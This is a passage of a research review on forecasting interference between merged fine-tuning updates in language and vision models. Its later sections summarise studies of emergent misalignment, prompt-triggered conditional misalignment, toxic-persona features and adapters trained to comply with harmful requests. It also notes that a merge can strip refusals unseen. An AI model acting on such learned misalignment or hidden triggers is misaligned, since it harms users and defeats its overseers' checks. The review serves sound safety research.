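or B's effect on the model trained on A, minus its effect on the base.

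In the earlier toy network, the output was the first weight times the second, and B's update added 1 to the second weight. The Jacobian-vector product for B's update therefore equals the first weight, which is 4 at the base and 5 after A's update. The difference of 1 exactly equals the interaction.

In CLIP, B's first-order effects on the two models were almost equally large, but the cosine between them was only about 0.11. The difference between these effects, which is the first-order interaction between A's and B's updates, is therefore about 1.3 times as large as either effect. A's accuracy still barely changes, so most of these changes in logits are evidently too small, or in the wrong direction, to alter the predicted class.

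Hidekel and Raviv also tested whether derivatives taken at the base model predict the actual change poorly only because the base is far from the receiving model. When they took the derivatives at points just as far from the receiving model but in random directions, the cosine with the actual change was still 0.945. The cosine was 0.35 when they took them at a model fine-tuned on a third task. Across nine such points, accuracy depended almost entirely on how far the point had moved back along A's own update, so the base predicts poorly mainly because it lacks A's fine-tuning.

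This difference appears early. During fine-tuning on A, the effect of B's update had typically rotated 45 degrees after 16 of the 2,000 training steps, and it stopped rotating after about 50. By then the weights had moved only a fifth of their final distance. The effects of random updates rotated on the same schedule, so fine-tuning on A changes how the model responds to weight changes in general.

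The choice of model at which to take derivatives also affects practical results. Hidekel and Raviv used Jacobian-vector products to adjust the coefficients of an existing six-task merge with an average accuracy of 87.5%. Accuracy rose to 90.6% when they took the derivatives at the merged model, but fell to 83.7% when they took them at the base model.

This is consistent with Yoshida and colleagues' results, because the Jacobian of a linearized model is the same everywhere, so the base and the receiving model give identical forecasts. But we should not expect τJp to predict interference between ordinary fine-tuned models, at least for CLIP. Linearizing the models makes τJp valid but lowers accuracy. Hidekel and Raviv found an average single-task accuracy of 87.5% for linearized models and 93.8% for ordinary ones. They did not test models trained with the penalties described above. Sommariva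 and colleagues' networks would be a good test, because they are ordinary networks trained to behave linearly.

### Complete merges and language models

A complete merge moves the weights much further than adding a fraction of one update, so the first-order forecast becomes less accurate. Hidekel and Raviv tested this with five merging methods, including three discussed earlier. The other two were Iso-CTS (a variant of Iso-C) and RegMean, which chooses each layer's weights to reproduce the outputs of the single-task models. The forecasts below use either one reading at the receiving model or two readings, taken a quarter and three quarters of the way from that model to the merged weights.

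| Merging method | Cosine with actual change, one reading | Cosine, two readings | Accuracy error, one reading | Accuracy error, two readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegMean | 0.76 | 0.98 | 4.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Iso-C | 0.79 | 0.99 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Iso-CTS | 0.79 | 0.99 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| TIES | 0.67 | 0.96 | 11.8 | 3.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.72 | 0.98 | 11.3 | 3.1 |

Two readings restore most of the accuracy, but they are an odd way to test a single merge. Hidekel and Raviv found that, in a language model with 1.4 billion weights, a Jacobian-vector product took about 2.4 times as long as running the model normally. Once the merged weights exist, running the merged model on the same examples and checking the result takes less compute.

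The method saves time when a developer wants to compare many versions of a merge, because a single measurement gives forecasts for every strength. In one test, Hidekel and Raviv took measurements at a merged model and used them to rank 60 nearby sets of coefficients. The rank correlation with actual accuracy was 0.947, compared with 0.955 from building and testing each model on the same images, and each forecast took about a thousandth of the time. But screening a hundred behaviors for harm in either direction would take 9,900 Jacobian-vector products, one for each ordered pair.

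The language-model evidence comes from small pilot studies with LoRA. Hidekel and Raviv again compared the forecast and actual changes in logits.

| Model | Fine-tunes or pairs | Cosine, receiving model | Cosine, base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 3 tasks | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-410M | 5 tasks | 0.92 | 0.23–0.68 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 ordered pairs | 0.97–0.98 | 0.53–0.54 |

Taking the derivatives at the receiving model still works better than taking them at the base, but the base is more informative for the Pythia models than for CLIP. In these tests, the models predicted each next token of an existing text. When Pythia-410M wrote its own text, the forecast had a rank correlation of only 0.02 with how much the writing deteriorated, compared with 0.77 for the change in loss on existing text. This is possibly because the forecast assumes a fixed text, while changing an early word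 can alter everything that follows.

### Comparing outputs directly

Researchers can also compare the outputs of the fine-tuned models without computing derivatives. *DivMerge* does this for versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B fine-tuned on seven GLUE tasks. It uses inputs from one task to measure how far each model's next-token distribution diverges from that of the model fine-tuned on that task. It then compares the divergence with each model's accuracy on the task.

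Models with more similar outputs usually did better. The average rank correlation was 0.77 for the Kullback–Leibler divergence and 0.82 for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of it. However, each comparison includes the task's own model, which has a divergence of zero and the highest accuracy. Because that model always ranks first on both measures, the average correlation across the seven models would be about 0.38 even if the other six were in random order. Without the task's own model, the two averages would fall to about 0.64 and 0.71, and the Jensen–Shannon correlation for QQP, a duplicate-question task, would fall from 0.34 to slightly below zero.

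These correlations also reflect how related the tasks are, because none of the models in the comparison are merged. Unsurprisingly, a model with similar outputs to the QNLI model tends to be good at QNLI, but that doesn't show that the two models will merge well.

For merging, the evidence comes from *DivMerge*, which adjusts the merging coefficients to reduce the divergence between the merged model's outputs and those of each single-task model on that task's inputs. The total divergence is zero exactly when the merged model reproduces every single-task model on its own task. With separate coefficients for each layer, merged pairs kept an average of 99.2% of single-task performance, compared with 88.5% for plain averaging and 94.1% for TIES. Output divergence is therefore a good guide for improving a merge, but using it this way requires running candidate merges and does not predict interference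 from the updates alone.

### The need for example inputs

All of these methods need data as well as weights. Hidekel and Raviv used 256 unlabeled images per task, although their coefficient adjustment still helped when they used only 32. With as few as 25 examples, *DivMerge* outperformed methods that use no data. These samples are small and need no labels, but a developer who downloads two fine-tuned models may not know what data to use.

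Weight comparisons can still help. To save time in large merges, Hidekel and Raviv use 16 vectors per task to summarize how the task's outputs respond to weight changes. Each vector has as many entries as an update, and the inner products of B's update with A's vectors approximately predict the update's effect on A. This is a comparison in weight space, but A's inputs and the model receiving the update determine the vectors, and A's own update is not a substitute for them.

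The choice of inputs also limits what a forecast can show. If A trained a model to refuse dangerous requests and the sample contains only ordinary questions, B's update could remove the refusals and the forecast wouldn't show it.

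## Whether interaction depends on the prompt as well as the pair

Cosine similarity, subspace overlap and CKA each give one number for a pair of updates. If the pair interacts strongly on some prompts and barely on others, that number can at best predict the average interaction across prompts. Methods that use data don't have this limit, and Hidekel and Raviv could forecast which individual images would change class. A weight comparison misses more when interaction varies more between prompts, and Zhu and colleagues measured this variation in language models.

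### An interaction ratio

They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B on math, code, general instructions and safety data, with three random seeds per task. For each pair of tasks, they added the two updates to the base at every combination of strengths from 0 to 1.2, in steps of 0.2:

θ = θ_base + ατ_A + βτ_B

This gives a 7 × 7 grid of models, of which 36 contain both updates. For each of these, they predicted the logits for the next token as if the two effects simply added up:

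ℓ_add = ℓ(α, 0) + ℓ(0, β) − ℓ(0, 0)

The prediction uses each update's actual effect at the strength in question, so if one update's effect grows unevenly with its strength, that by itself doesn't count as interaction.

Zhu and colleagues then converted the logits to probabilities and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) to compare the merged model with the prediction and with the base model. The interaction ratio is

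R = average JSD(merged, predicted) / average JSD(merged, base)

Both averages cover the 36 models and 60 prompts of one kind, and the reported ratio is the mean over the three seeds. R is zero if the updates combine additively. In the invented sycophancy example, where the additive prediction on log-odds was 51% and the merged model reached 70%, R would be about 9%.

Longer updates move a model further, which could make them look less additive. For their main results, Zhu and colleagues therefore rescaled all the updates to the same length, a step they call norm matching. This isolates the effect of direction, but the rescaled updates are no longer exactly the ones training produced.

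### The same pair on different prompts

The main comparison is between code+math and code+safety, which share a code adapter. The last column, calculated from Zhu and colleagues' averages, compares the size of the interaction before dividing by the distance from the base model.

| Prompts | R, code+math | R, code+safety | Difference in points (95% interval) | Undivided interaction, code+safety relative to code+math |
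|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.1 (−0.8 to 0.9) | 2.4 times |
| Code | 2.5% | 8.5% | 6.0 (4.1 to 7.9) | 4.7 times |
| Instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% | 7.6 (5.6 to 9.7) | 15 times |
| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% | 2.0 (−0.03 to 4.1) | 9.8 times |

The code+safety merge is much less additive than the code+math merge on code prompts, but the two merges have almost the same ratio on math prompts. The differences on code and instruction prompts also appeared in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, in Llama-3.1-8B, and with full fine-tuning of the smallest model.

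The two pairs show no difference on math prompts partly because the interaction is divided by how far the merged model moved from the base. On those prompts, the interaction was 2.4 times as large for code+safety, but the merged model had also moved 2.3 times as far. Without the division, code+safety interacts more on all four kinds of prompts, so a single number per pair could rank the two correctly. That number would not capture how the gap varies with the prompt, which is six times as wide on instruction prompts as on math prompts.

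These figures also cover only the first token of each response. Zhu and colleagues ran a second test on whole reference answers to public problems. The pairs differed by 3.7 points on code and 1.9 points on math, so even the divided measure differs on math once it includes later tokens. They also ran the code that the models wrote. On one benchmark, the size of the interaction in the pass rate differed between the pairs by 4.1 points, with an interval from −2.4 to 12.6. On another, the difference was about zero. These tests were too imprecise to show whether the interaction affects whether the code works.

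Zhu and colleagues later trained adapters for summarization and English–French translation, and measured nine new pairs on six kinds of prompts. The ratio for safety+translation ranged from 3.8% on math prompts to 38.7% on summarization prompts. Across all 54 ratios, the kind of prompt accounts for 64% of the variance and the pair for 14%. The remaining 22% comes from particular combinations of pair and prompt and from measurement noise. The split is similar on a logarithmic scale.

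A weight statistic can capture only the 14%. Developers who know what prompts a model will receive may not need the statistic to predict the 64%, since they can compare pairs on those prompts alone. Even then, a statistic that perfectly predicted each pair's average would correlate at only about 0.62 with the ratios on a given kind of prompt. These shares are rough because they come from only six tasks.

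### Prompt templates

Developers usually put fine-tuning examples in a template, fixed text that marks where the instruction ends and the response begins. Zhu and colleagues trained all their adapters with the template from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. They then measured the difference between code+safety and code+math on the same 60 public coding prompts in three formats:

| Format | Difference in R, in points (95% interval) |
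|---|---|
| No template | 6.9 (3.7 to 10.9) |
| Alpaca template, used in training | 0.3 (−0.2 to 0.9) |
| ChatML, a chat template not used in training | 12.5 (7.7 to 20.9) |

They had predicted that the difference would also disappear with ChatML, and it nearly doubled instead.

The training template lowers R by increasing its denominator, not by making the updates combine more additively in absolute terms. In his companion study, Zhu found that the template increased the merged model's divergence from the base about 13-fold, from 0.025 to 0.32, because both adapters had learned to respond to it. The interaction did not shrink, and in some cases it more than doubled. R also fell with two other phrasings of the instruction template, in all 18 combinations of template, pair and seed. An unrelated prefix of the same length increased both the numerator and the denominator and had no consistent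 effect on R.

A low ratio under the training template therefore means that the interaction is small compared with what fine-tuning changed. That may be all that matters to someone who will always use that template, but it is weak evidence about other formats. The ratio also depends on how many updates the model contains. With the template and full-strength updates, R was 0.3% for two tasks, 20% for four and 82% for six.

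Prompts that resemble the training data can also bring out a behavior that ordinary prompts don't. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat responses. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when the mixture was 90% insecure code. When a system prompt told the models to write their answers to the same questions as Python strings, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

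They also trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful responses. Misaligned answers almost disappeared, but they were still ten times as common with the coding prompt, at 0.41%. These experiments used mixed and sequential training instead of merging, and had no additive prediction to compare with, so they did not measure interaction. The results don't contradict Zhu's, because Dubiński and colleagues counted bad answers and did not divide by the total change. But they are another reason to test combined behaviors in more than one format.

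A merge can also damage the model's output format. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) compares the updates of a reasoning model and an instruction-following model and finds their main directions almost orthogonal in every layer. It warns that a merge of the two can still fail to produce the marker that ends the model's reasoning. A test without reasoning prompts would not detect this failure.

### Two updates for the same task

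To give the ratio a scale, Zhu and colleagues paired the code updates with random directions of the same length and with code updates from other seeds. These are the ratios on code prompts:

| Added to the code update | R |
|---|---|
| A random direction | 0.4% |
| Math update | 2.5% |
| Safety update | 8.5% |
| Code update from another seed | 9.3% |

They had expected two updates for the same task to combine almost additively, but these combined the least additively of all. They say the ratio is higher when the two updates are more related, which would support the idea that similar updates interact more.

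One problem with that reading is that it lacks a separate measure showing that code is more closely related to safety than to math, and most people would guess the opposite. Without such a measure, only the two ends of the scale are clearly in order.

A second code update also repeats what the first one did. Suppose each update alone raises the log-odds of the right token from 0 to 3, and both together raise it to 4. The additive prediction is 6, so the interaction is large. The second update did no harm, but there was less left for it to improve. Zhu and colleagues warn that adding the same effect twice mixes relatedness with curvature, so they treat 9.3% only as an upper reference point.

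Updates for the same task were only slightly more similar in weight space than updates for different tasks, with an average cosine 0.018 higher. The 18 updates for the six tasks had a participation ratio of 16.7, so they pointed in almost as many independent directions as there were updates. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the cosine gap was 0.0045, which could be due to chance (p = 0.11), yet code+safety still had a ratio 6.2 points higher than code+math on code prompts. Two code updates must overlap mainly in how they change the model's output, which the cosine reveals little about.

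The low ratio for random directions doesn't show that orthogonal updates are safe to combine, either. A random change of this size may have little effect on the output, which would leave almost nothing to interact.

### Predicting the interaction of new pairs

Before training the summarization and translation adapters, Zhu and colleagues predicted that both would interact most with safety and instructions, less with code and least with math. They then averaged R over the six kinds of prompts and compared each of the four pairs predicted to interact most with each of the two predicted to interact least. All eight comparisons came out as predicted.

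The exact p-value is 0.083. As with the Mantel test, Zhu and colleagues reassigned the task labels to see how often chance would do as well. The four original tasks allow only 12 different assignments, and only the real one got all eight comparisons right. The lowest possible p-value was therefore 1/12, so 0.083 reflects the small number of tasks, not poor predictions.

The predictions worked better on some prompts than on others. All eight predictions held on instruction, safety and summarization prompts, six held on translation prompts, four on code prompts and three on math prompts. Guessing would get four right on average. Finer distinctions were also harder to predict, and the high pairs had a larger interaction than the middle pairs in only five of eight comparisons.

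These predictions were based on the type of task and used no weights. They may not depend on how two tasks relate. Both low pairs include math, and all four high pairs include safety or instructions, so knowing that math updates interact little with anything would be enough to make the predictions. That could be expressed with one number per task, without comparing updates.

Weight statistics did worse. Zhu and colleagues report that cosine similarity, sign conflicts and the overlap of singular subspaces failed to predict the nine new pairs. The correlation for cosine similarity was 0.25. With nine pairs, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8 even if the pairs are independent, so the result doesn't rule out a useful relationship.

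All the results on the interaction ratio come from Zhu and two coauthors, who worked mostly with small Qwen models. They wrote down many predictions in advance and reported those that failed, so selective reporting is less of a worry. But no other group appears to have repeated the measurements, and results from six tasks may not hold for other tasks.

### Why interaction is not the same as collapse

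As the example of two code updates showed, a large interaction need not harm a model. A merge can also fail with no interaction at all. Suppose that, on some prompt, the correct token's logit is 3 higher than the next-highest logit. Six updates each reduce this lead by 1, and their effects add exactly. Any one update leaves a lead of 2, so every single-task model answers correctly. All six together turn the lead into a deficit of 3, so the merged model answers incorrectly.

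To test whether real collapses come from interaction, Zhu removed the interaction from a running model. He applied the four-model formula to the hidden states at a given layer and called the result the cross-term. Subtracting it from the merged model's hidden state leaves the state that would have resulted if the two effects had simply added. He first tried this in merges of two updates. Erasing the cross-term in an early layer had almost no effect on the output because later layers rebuilt about 99% of the cross-term. Erasing it near the output worked better, removing 56% of the interaction ratio for code+safety on code prompts. Random changes of the same size made the ratio worse.

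So the cross-term contributes to non-additivity in the output. But these merges had lost little ability, and erasing the cross-term did not bring the merged model's answers closer to the code model's.

Zhu then tested merges that had collapsed. He added six updates to Qwen2.5-1.5B at 1.5 times their normal strength. The code models had scored about 0.9 on coding prompts, but the merged models scored 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67 in the three seeds. Erasing the entire cross-term near the output, at the last token of the prompt, did not change any of the three scores. In a 7-billion-parameter model with three updates at double strength, the same procedure recovered at most 4% of the drop in score.

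Erasing the cross-term at one token is a weak test, because the model can form a new one at every token it generates. Zhu repeated the experiment on the smaller model, holding its hidden states at the additive values at every token. The scores were between 0.25 and 0.39. One seed recovered 27% of its loss and the other two got worse. The merged model was still broken when Zhu forced the updates to combine additively, so most of the damage must come from their separate effects.

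When Zhu removed only a quarter of the cross-term at every token, however, the coding score rose in all three seeds, by 0.24, 0.10 and 0.01. The same change made the code models' reference answers less likely, and he has no explanation for it. Partial erasure may therefore help somewhat, although complete erasure doesn't repair the collapse.

The interaction ratio also poorly predicts how badly a merge fails. Across 27 combinations of seed, strength and number of updates, its correlation with the drop in score was 0.39. Among merges of six updates, the correlation was −0.32, because the ratio was already close to its maximum while the damage kept growing with strength.

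The ratio was not useful for comparing merging methods. In the collapsed 1.5-billion-parameter merges, TIES had the highest ratio, at 0.93, and the best coding score, at 0.84, while task arithmetic had a ratio of 0.64 and a score of 0.42. Much of the gap in the ratio comes from using a different additive prediction for each method. With a common prediction, the methods had nearly identical ratios. The distance between the merged model's hidden states and those of the single-task models ranked the methods almost perfectly, and did so again in the 7-billion-parameter model, although only one of three seeds there met Zhu's criterion for collapse. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that differences between hidden states are associated with collapse.

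A statistic can therefore predict collapse well and interaction badly, or the reverse. Lee and colleagues' variance score identified most of their destructive merges, largely because it reflects the size of the updates. Norm matching removes differences in size, so the score's success at predicting collapse is no reason to expect it to predict Zhu and colleagues' ratios.

Whether a merged model collapses also depends on the prompt. When Lee and colleagues merged the Math and Coder specialists of Qwen2.5-7B, the merged model scored 22.0% on the math problems of GSM8K, compared with 84.4% and 81.8% for the specialists. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, it scored 50.0%, slightly better than either specialist. A weight statistic that correctly flagged this merge as harmful would still not show which of the two abilities had collapsed.

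## Whether the findings carry over from tasks to dispositions

Most of the evidence comes from tasks with right answers, such as classifying images or solving math problems. Researchers measure dispositions such as sycophancy differently from tasks, and models may also learn them differently. Few experiments have tested how two dispositions combine.

### Why dispositions may behave differently

Dispositions have no answer key, so researchers usually ask a model open-ended questions and have a second model judge the answers, which makes the scores noisier than task scores. Nadaf's judge rated answers from 0 to 100 but used only about ten different values, so the share of answers below his cutoff of 30 mostly depended on how often the judge gave one particular score.

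The choice of measure can also change the result. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to be high or low in each of the Big Five personality traits and merged five updates at a time. They checked how closely each trait followed the strength of its update. The correlation averaged 0.575 when GPT scored interview answers, but 0.180 when they analyzed word choice in the models' short self-descriptions.

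A single label can cover several behaviors. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) finds that agreeing with a user's false claims and praising the user correspond to nearly orthogonal directions in a model's activations. Behaviors with different labels may also share a cause. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scores 24 models on 37 alignment behaviors and finds that most of the scores are positively correlated across models. These correlations do not show that training one behavior changes another, because a careful developer may have worked on all of them.

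Dispositions may also draw on a trait that the base model already has. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice in any of eight domains, including health and car maintenance, or on insecure code. They broke the model's activations down into about two million simpler features. One of these, which they call the toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, so the trait must have been available before the fine-tuning.

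If many narrow updates amplify the same trait, they could interact strongly even when their weights look unrelated, as Zhu and colleagues' two code updates did.

Dispositions may be simpler than tasks in that they depend less on changes that vary with the input. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, split what a LoRA adapter adds to each layer's output into an average, which is the same for every input, and a remainder. When they removed the average, the adapters kept 61% of their gain on 17 tasks but only 33% on four traits, such as talking like a pirate. Comparing adapters' averages might therefore reveal more about dispositions than about tasks.

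### Identifying an update

Even when a model's weights show what it was trained on, they may not show how that training will interact with other training. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) studied 38 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using hypotheses and success criteria fixed in advance. He trained ten healthy adapters by SFT on good responses and 14 others by DPO with reversed preferences, eight favoring harmful answers and six favoring unhelpful ones. He built ten more directly from activation differences, without training, and took the last four from a pilot study.

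For each weight matrix, Paul recorded the size of the update, how evenly its singular values were spread, and the cosines between its main output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. A simple classifier used these numbers to separate every pair of categories perfectly.

This test was easier than it sounds. The DPO adapters all had the same random seed and settings, and those with the same objective differed mainly in their number of training steps, so a random split puts adapters very similar to each test adapter in the classifier's training set. The healthy adapters were also trained with SFT rather than DPO, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the two methods apart. A DPO adapter trained on ordinary preferences would have been a useful control. The classifier failed on the adapters built without training, rating all of them healthier than any DPO adapter, but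 those adapters also made the model produce gibberish.

Paul then gave the models 330 harmful requests. The adapters trained to favor harmful answers complied with 26.6% of them on average, and the healthy adapters with 11.2%. Across the 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the classifier's estimate of how likely an adapter was to be unhealthy had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance. Paul notes that this mostly reflects the difference between the two groups. If every DPO adapter had complied more often than every healthy one, a score that only separated the groups would have had a correlation of 0.85. The adapters trained to favor unhelpful answers complied with only 15.3% of the requests, although the classifier rated them almost certain to be unhealthy.

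Among the adapters trained to favor harmful answers, update size predicted compliance with a rank correlation of about 0.99, and both grew with the number of training steps.

Paul also trained classifiers on the models' hidden states, and these identified the objective perfectly too. He compared the directions the classifiers used with the main output directions of the updates. The highest cosine was 0.098, and he concluded that weights and activations share almost no geometric structure. But the cosine may be low because he adapted the attention query and value matrices, whose outputs have different coordinates from the hidden states. Comparing the classifiers' directions with the updates' input directions would have been fairer.

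These results concern one adapter at a time. Paul did not train an adapter on both objectives or merge adapters trained on each, so the study provides no evidence about how the trained behaviors interact.

### Similarity that is not specific to the behavior

A cosine can be far above chance without measuring anything specific to a disposition. Nadaf calculated the cosine between the first fine-tuning step and the direction in weight space that most quickly raises a misalignment score (the log-probability of misaligned answers relative to well-behaved ones).

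| First training step | Cosine with the misalignment direction |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.000003 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Ordinary benign chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code, no longer matched to the requests | 0.0316 |

Benign chat looks even more closely related to misalignment than insecure code does when both are compared with the random baseline. Nadaf found a small difference with a tighter control, in which the same code was presented as material for a security course. The first training step on insecure code raised the score about 7% more than the first step on the control. After 375 steps, however, the insecure-code models did not give misaligned answers more often. They did so 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the security-course models.

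Shared style is another possible source of similarity. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, trained adapters for two Qwen3-VL models to multiply by one of three methods: working in columns, splitting a number into parts, or rounding and then correcting. This is closer to a disposition than most tasks are, because the training instills a preferred way of working. Cosines between adapters for different methods averaged 0.106 in the smaller model and 0.045 in the larger one, compared with 0.255 and 0.148 between adapters trained on the same method with different seeds.

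The methods can therefore be told apart in the weights, but their main effect on behavior was the same. Across 432 tests of the smaller model (three adapters on 144 problems), the adapters corrected one wrong answer and made 113 right answers wrong. For the larger model, the counts were four and 117. A control adapter, trained only on the style of the worked solutions, also made many more answers wrong than it corrected.

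Balter and colleagues suggest that the training disrupts the model's own way of choosing a method. They left the style-only adapter out of their table of cosines, so it is unclear how much of the similarity between methods comes from style. They also did not merge the adapters.

### Misaligned models trained on different data

Emergent misalignment offers a test of whether models with the same disposition have similar updates. Nadaf compared three published LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. After he removed a component common to all three, the adapters' changes to hidden states still had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Benign adapters trained on advice in the same style would have been a stricter control.

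Training on bad financial advice also raised the misalignment score on medical questions by 51 nats (units of natural log-probability), while training on bad medical advice raised the score on financial questions by 11. Scores may be easier to shift on one set of questions than on the other, but a single cosine similarity for the pair of models still could not predict both numbers.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also finds common structure in activations. At three locations that misaligned models share, activations from one model can partly replace those from another. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) instead uses pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, to find the weights linked to emergent misalignment in models trained on the same three kinds of bad advice. The resulting sets of weights overlap more with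 each other than with a set for trivia questions. But trivia differs from advice in style as well as in harmfulness, so the overlap may partly reflect advice-giving.

Structure that is obvious in a model's activations may have no simple counterpart in its weights. Nadaf identified persona directions by having the model, before fine-tuning, read the same text attributed to either a reckless or a careful speaker. Removing these directions from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, although the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on. Preventing the weights from changing along the same directions left the rate of misaligned answers essentially unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% in that experiment's control.

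### Why a merge may not stand in for joint training

Nadaf's comparison of mixed training and merging, described at the start, also included a benign control. The bad data covered medicine, finance, sports and code. The table gives the rise in log-probability over the original model, in nats. The last two figures for the benign model were calculated from the differences he reports.

| Model | Misaligned answers | Well-behaved answers | Difference |
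|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on mixed bad data | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.3 |
| Four bad-data adapters merged | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| One model trained on mixed benign data | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

Nadaf chose the first column in advance as his main measure, and interprets the mixed model's lead there as the four domains reinforcing each other during training. But training on benign data produces most of the rise in both the first and last columns, so neither measures misalignment alone.

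Nadaf's statistic also differs from the interaction defined earlier, because it compares the mixed model with a merged model rather than with the sum of the separate effects. By his figures, training on one domain alone raised the first measure by about 118 nats, so four separate effects would add up to about 470, far more than the increase in either the mixed or the merged model. Nadaf did not use the sum as his baseline because the effect of a single domain saturates almost immediately, so no adapter could reach the sum.

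He also tested three pairs of domains. Training on finance and sports together exceeded merging the two by 6.0 nats, while the two pairs that included code showed no difference. When a judge scored the answers, the code and finance model was misaligned 41.0% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the four-domain model. The worst combinations therefore differ between the two measures, and three pairs are too few to test whether similarity predicts either result.

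Rounding can also make a merge differ from training. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compares LoRA adapters run separately from the base model with the same adapters merged into base weights stored at 16-bit precision. Only 3 of 51 adapters gave the same answer in both versions on at least 99% of prompts and had nearly the same overall scores. Rounding can erase small changes spread over many weights. Researchers studying weak dispositions could mistake this loss for interference between updates, even though it can happen with a single update.

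Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, reports that merging can bring back a behavior that training had suppressed. He trained one adapter for Qwen3-14B on medical text and another on medical instructions, then merged them as

θ = θ_base + ατ_text + (1 − α)τ_instruction

As α increased, the model began to show its reasoning again (in phrases such as "step by step"), even when the prompt forbade it.

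This may not be an interaction, because increasing α also weakens the instruction adapter, and a behavior that this adapter suppressed could return even if the two effects simply added up. Zou's main result, a 3- to 15-fold increase in visible reasoning, compares the text adapter alone (α = 1) with the instruction adapter alone (α = 0), so neither model contains both updates. Zou also found that the cosine between the updates was generally small and rose in later layers, but one pair of adapters is not enough to tell whether that matters.

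### Tests that combine dispositions

Sun and colleagues' personality updates provide the closest test of weight similarity. The updates had cosines above 0.3, which is high for separately trained updates, and Sun and colleagues attribute their weaker control over merged traits to this overlap. The correlation between an update's strength and the trait was above 0.9 for single updates, compared with 0.575 for merges of five.

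Overlap between the updates may partly explain the lower correlation in merges, but the range of strengths also differed. Sun and colleagues varied the strength of single updates up to 2.0, but only from 0.1 to 0.4 in merges, and a narrower range lowers a correlation even if the updates do not interfere. Removing sign conflicts with TIES raised the average correlation only to 0.577. DARE raised it to 0.646, although it leaves the updates' shared component just as large on average. The researchers built 128 merged models but did not test whether pairs of traits with more similar updates, as measured by cosine, interfered more.

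A smaller comparison suggests the opposite. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains Llama-3.1-8B to give explanations that faithfully reflect how it reached its answers. The updates for two objectives, early answering and filler token, are moderately similar and work well together. The update for a third objective, paraphrasing, points in nearly the opposite direction along the main axis of variation and tends to cancel the gains from the other two.

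This makes sense if the objectives follow the usual tests of the same names. A model that relies on its written reasoning should change its answer when researchers cut the reasoning short or replace it with filler, but not when they reword it. The first two objectives would therefore reward sensitivity to changes in the reasoning, and the third would reward insensitivity. But three updates give only three pairs to compare, and the method used to find the axis normally subtracts the average update first, which can make unrelated updates look opposed.

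*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies joint training without comparing weights. A student model trains on the output of a teacher model instructed to love two colors. For color pairs classed as opposed, one preference rose above the control and the other fell below it 58% of the time, compared with 22% for aligned pairs. The experiment had no students trained on one color at a time, so it can't separate interaction between the preferences from differences in how easily the student learns each color.

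Gröger and colleagues cover by far the most behaviors. They trained 75, including languages, personas and writing styles, in each of 14 models. For each behavior, they trained one constant vector per layer and added it to the hidden states. They compared the arrangement of these vectors across models, but not whether two behaviors could coexist. In an experiment that comes closer to measuring interference, they rotated one trait's vector toward another's, and half of the gain was gone at 26 degrees, compared with 50 degrees for rotations in general over a larger set of behaviors.

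At 26 degrees, the vector keeps 90% of its strength in its original direction, so most of the loss probably comes from the other trait. But some of these traits exclude each other, since a model can't answer entirely in both French and German. The 75 behaviors form 2,775 pairs, which would make a good test set if someone trained an ordinary update for each behavior and measured how the pairs interact.

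The receiving model seems to matter for dispositions too. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) first trains a model to link two behaviors, which leaves both at or near zero, and then fine-tunes it on one of them. In all three pairs tested, both behaviors increase, whereas the same fine-tuning without the earlier step increases only the behavior it targets. Comparing separate updates for the two behaviors, each trained from the original model, would miss a link that depends on earlier training.

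*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about activations. For refusal and sycophancy, the overlap between subspaces shows where changing one category of behavior might affect another. The size of the effect also depends on how closely each subspace aligns with the directions that determine the model's decision.

No published study appears to have compared weight similarity with measured interaction across many pairs of disposition updates. The closest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who included a safety adapter among their six tasks and found that weight statistics did not predict how new pairs interacted.

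### Forecasting from the training data

Another approach is to predict a disposition from the training data, before any update exists. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior, including deception and sycophancy. The task is to predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase one kind of misbehavior, by more than benign fine-tuning usually does.

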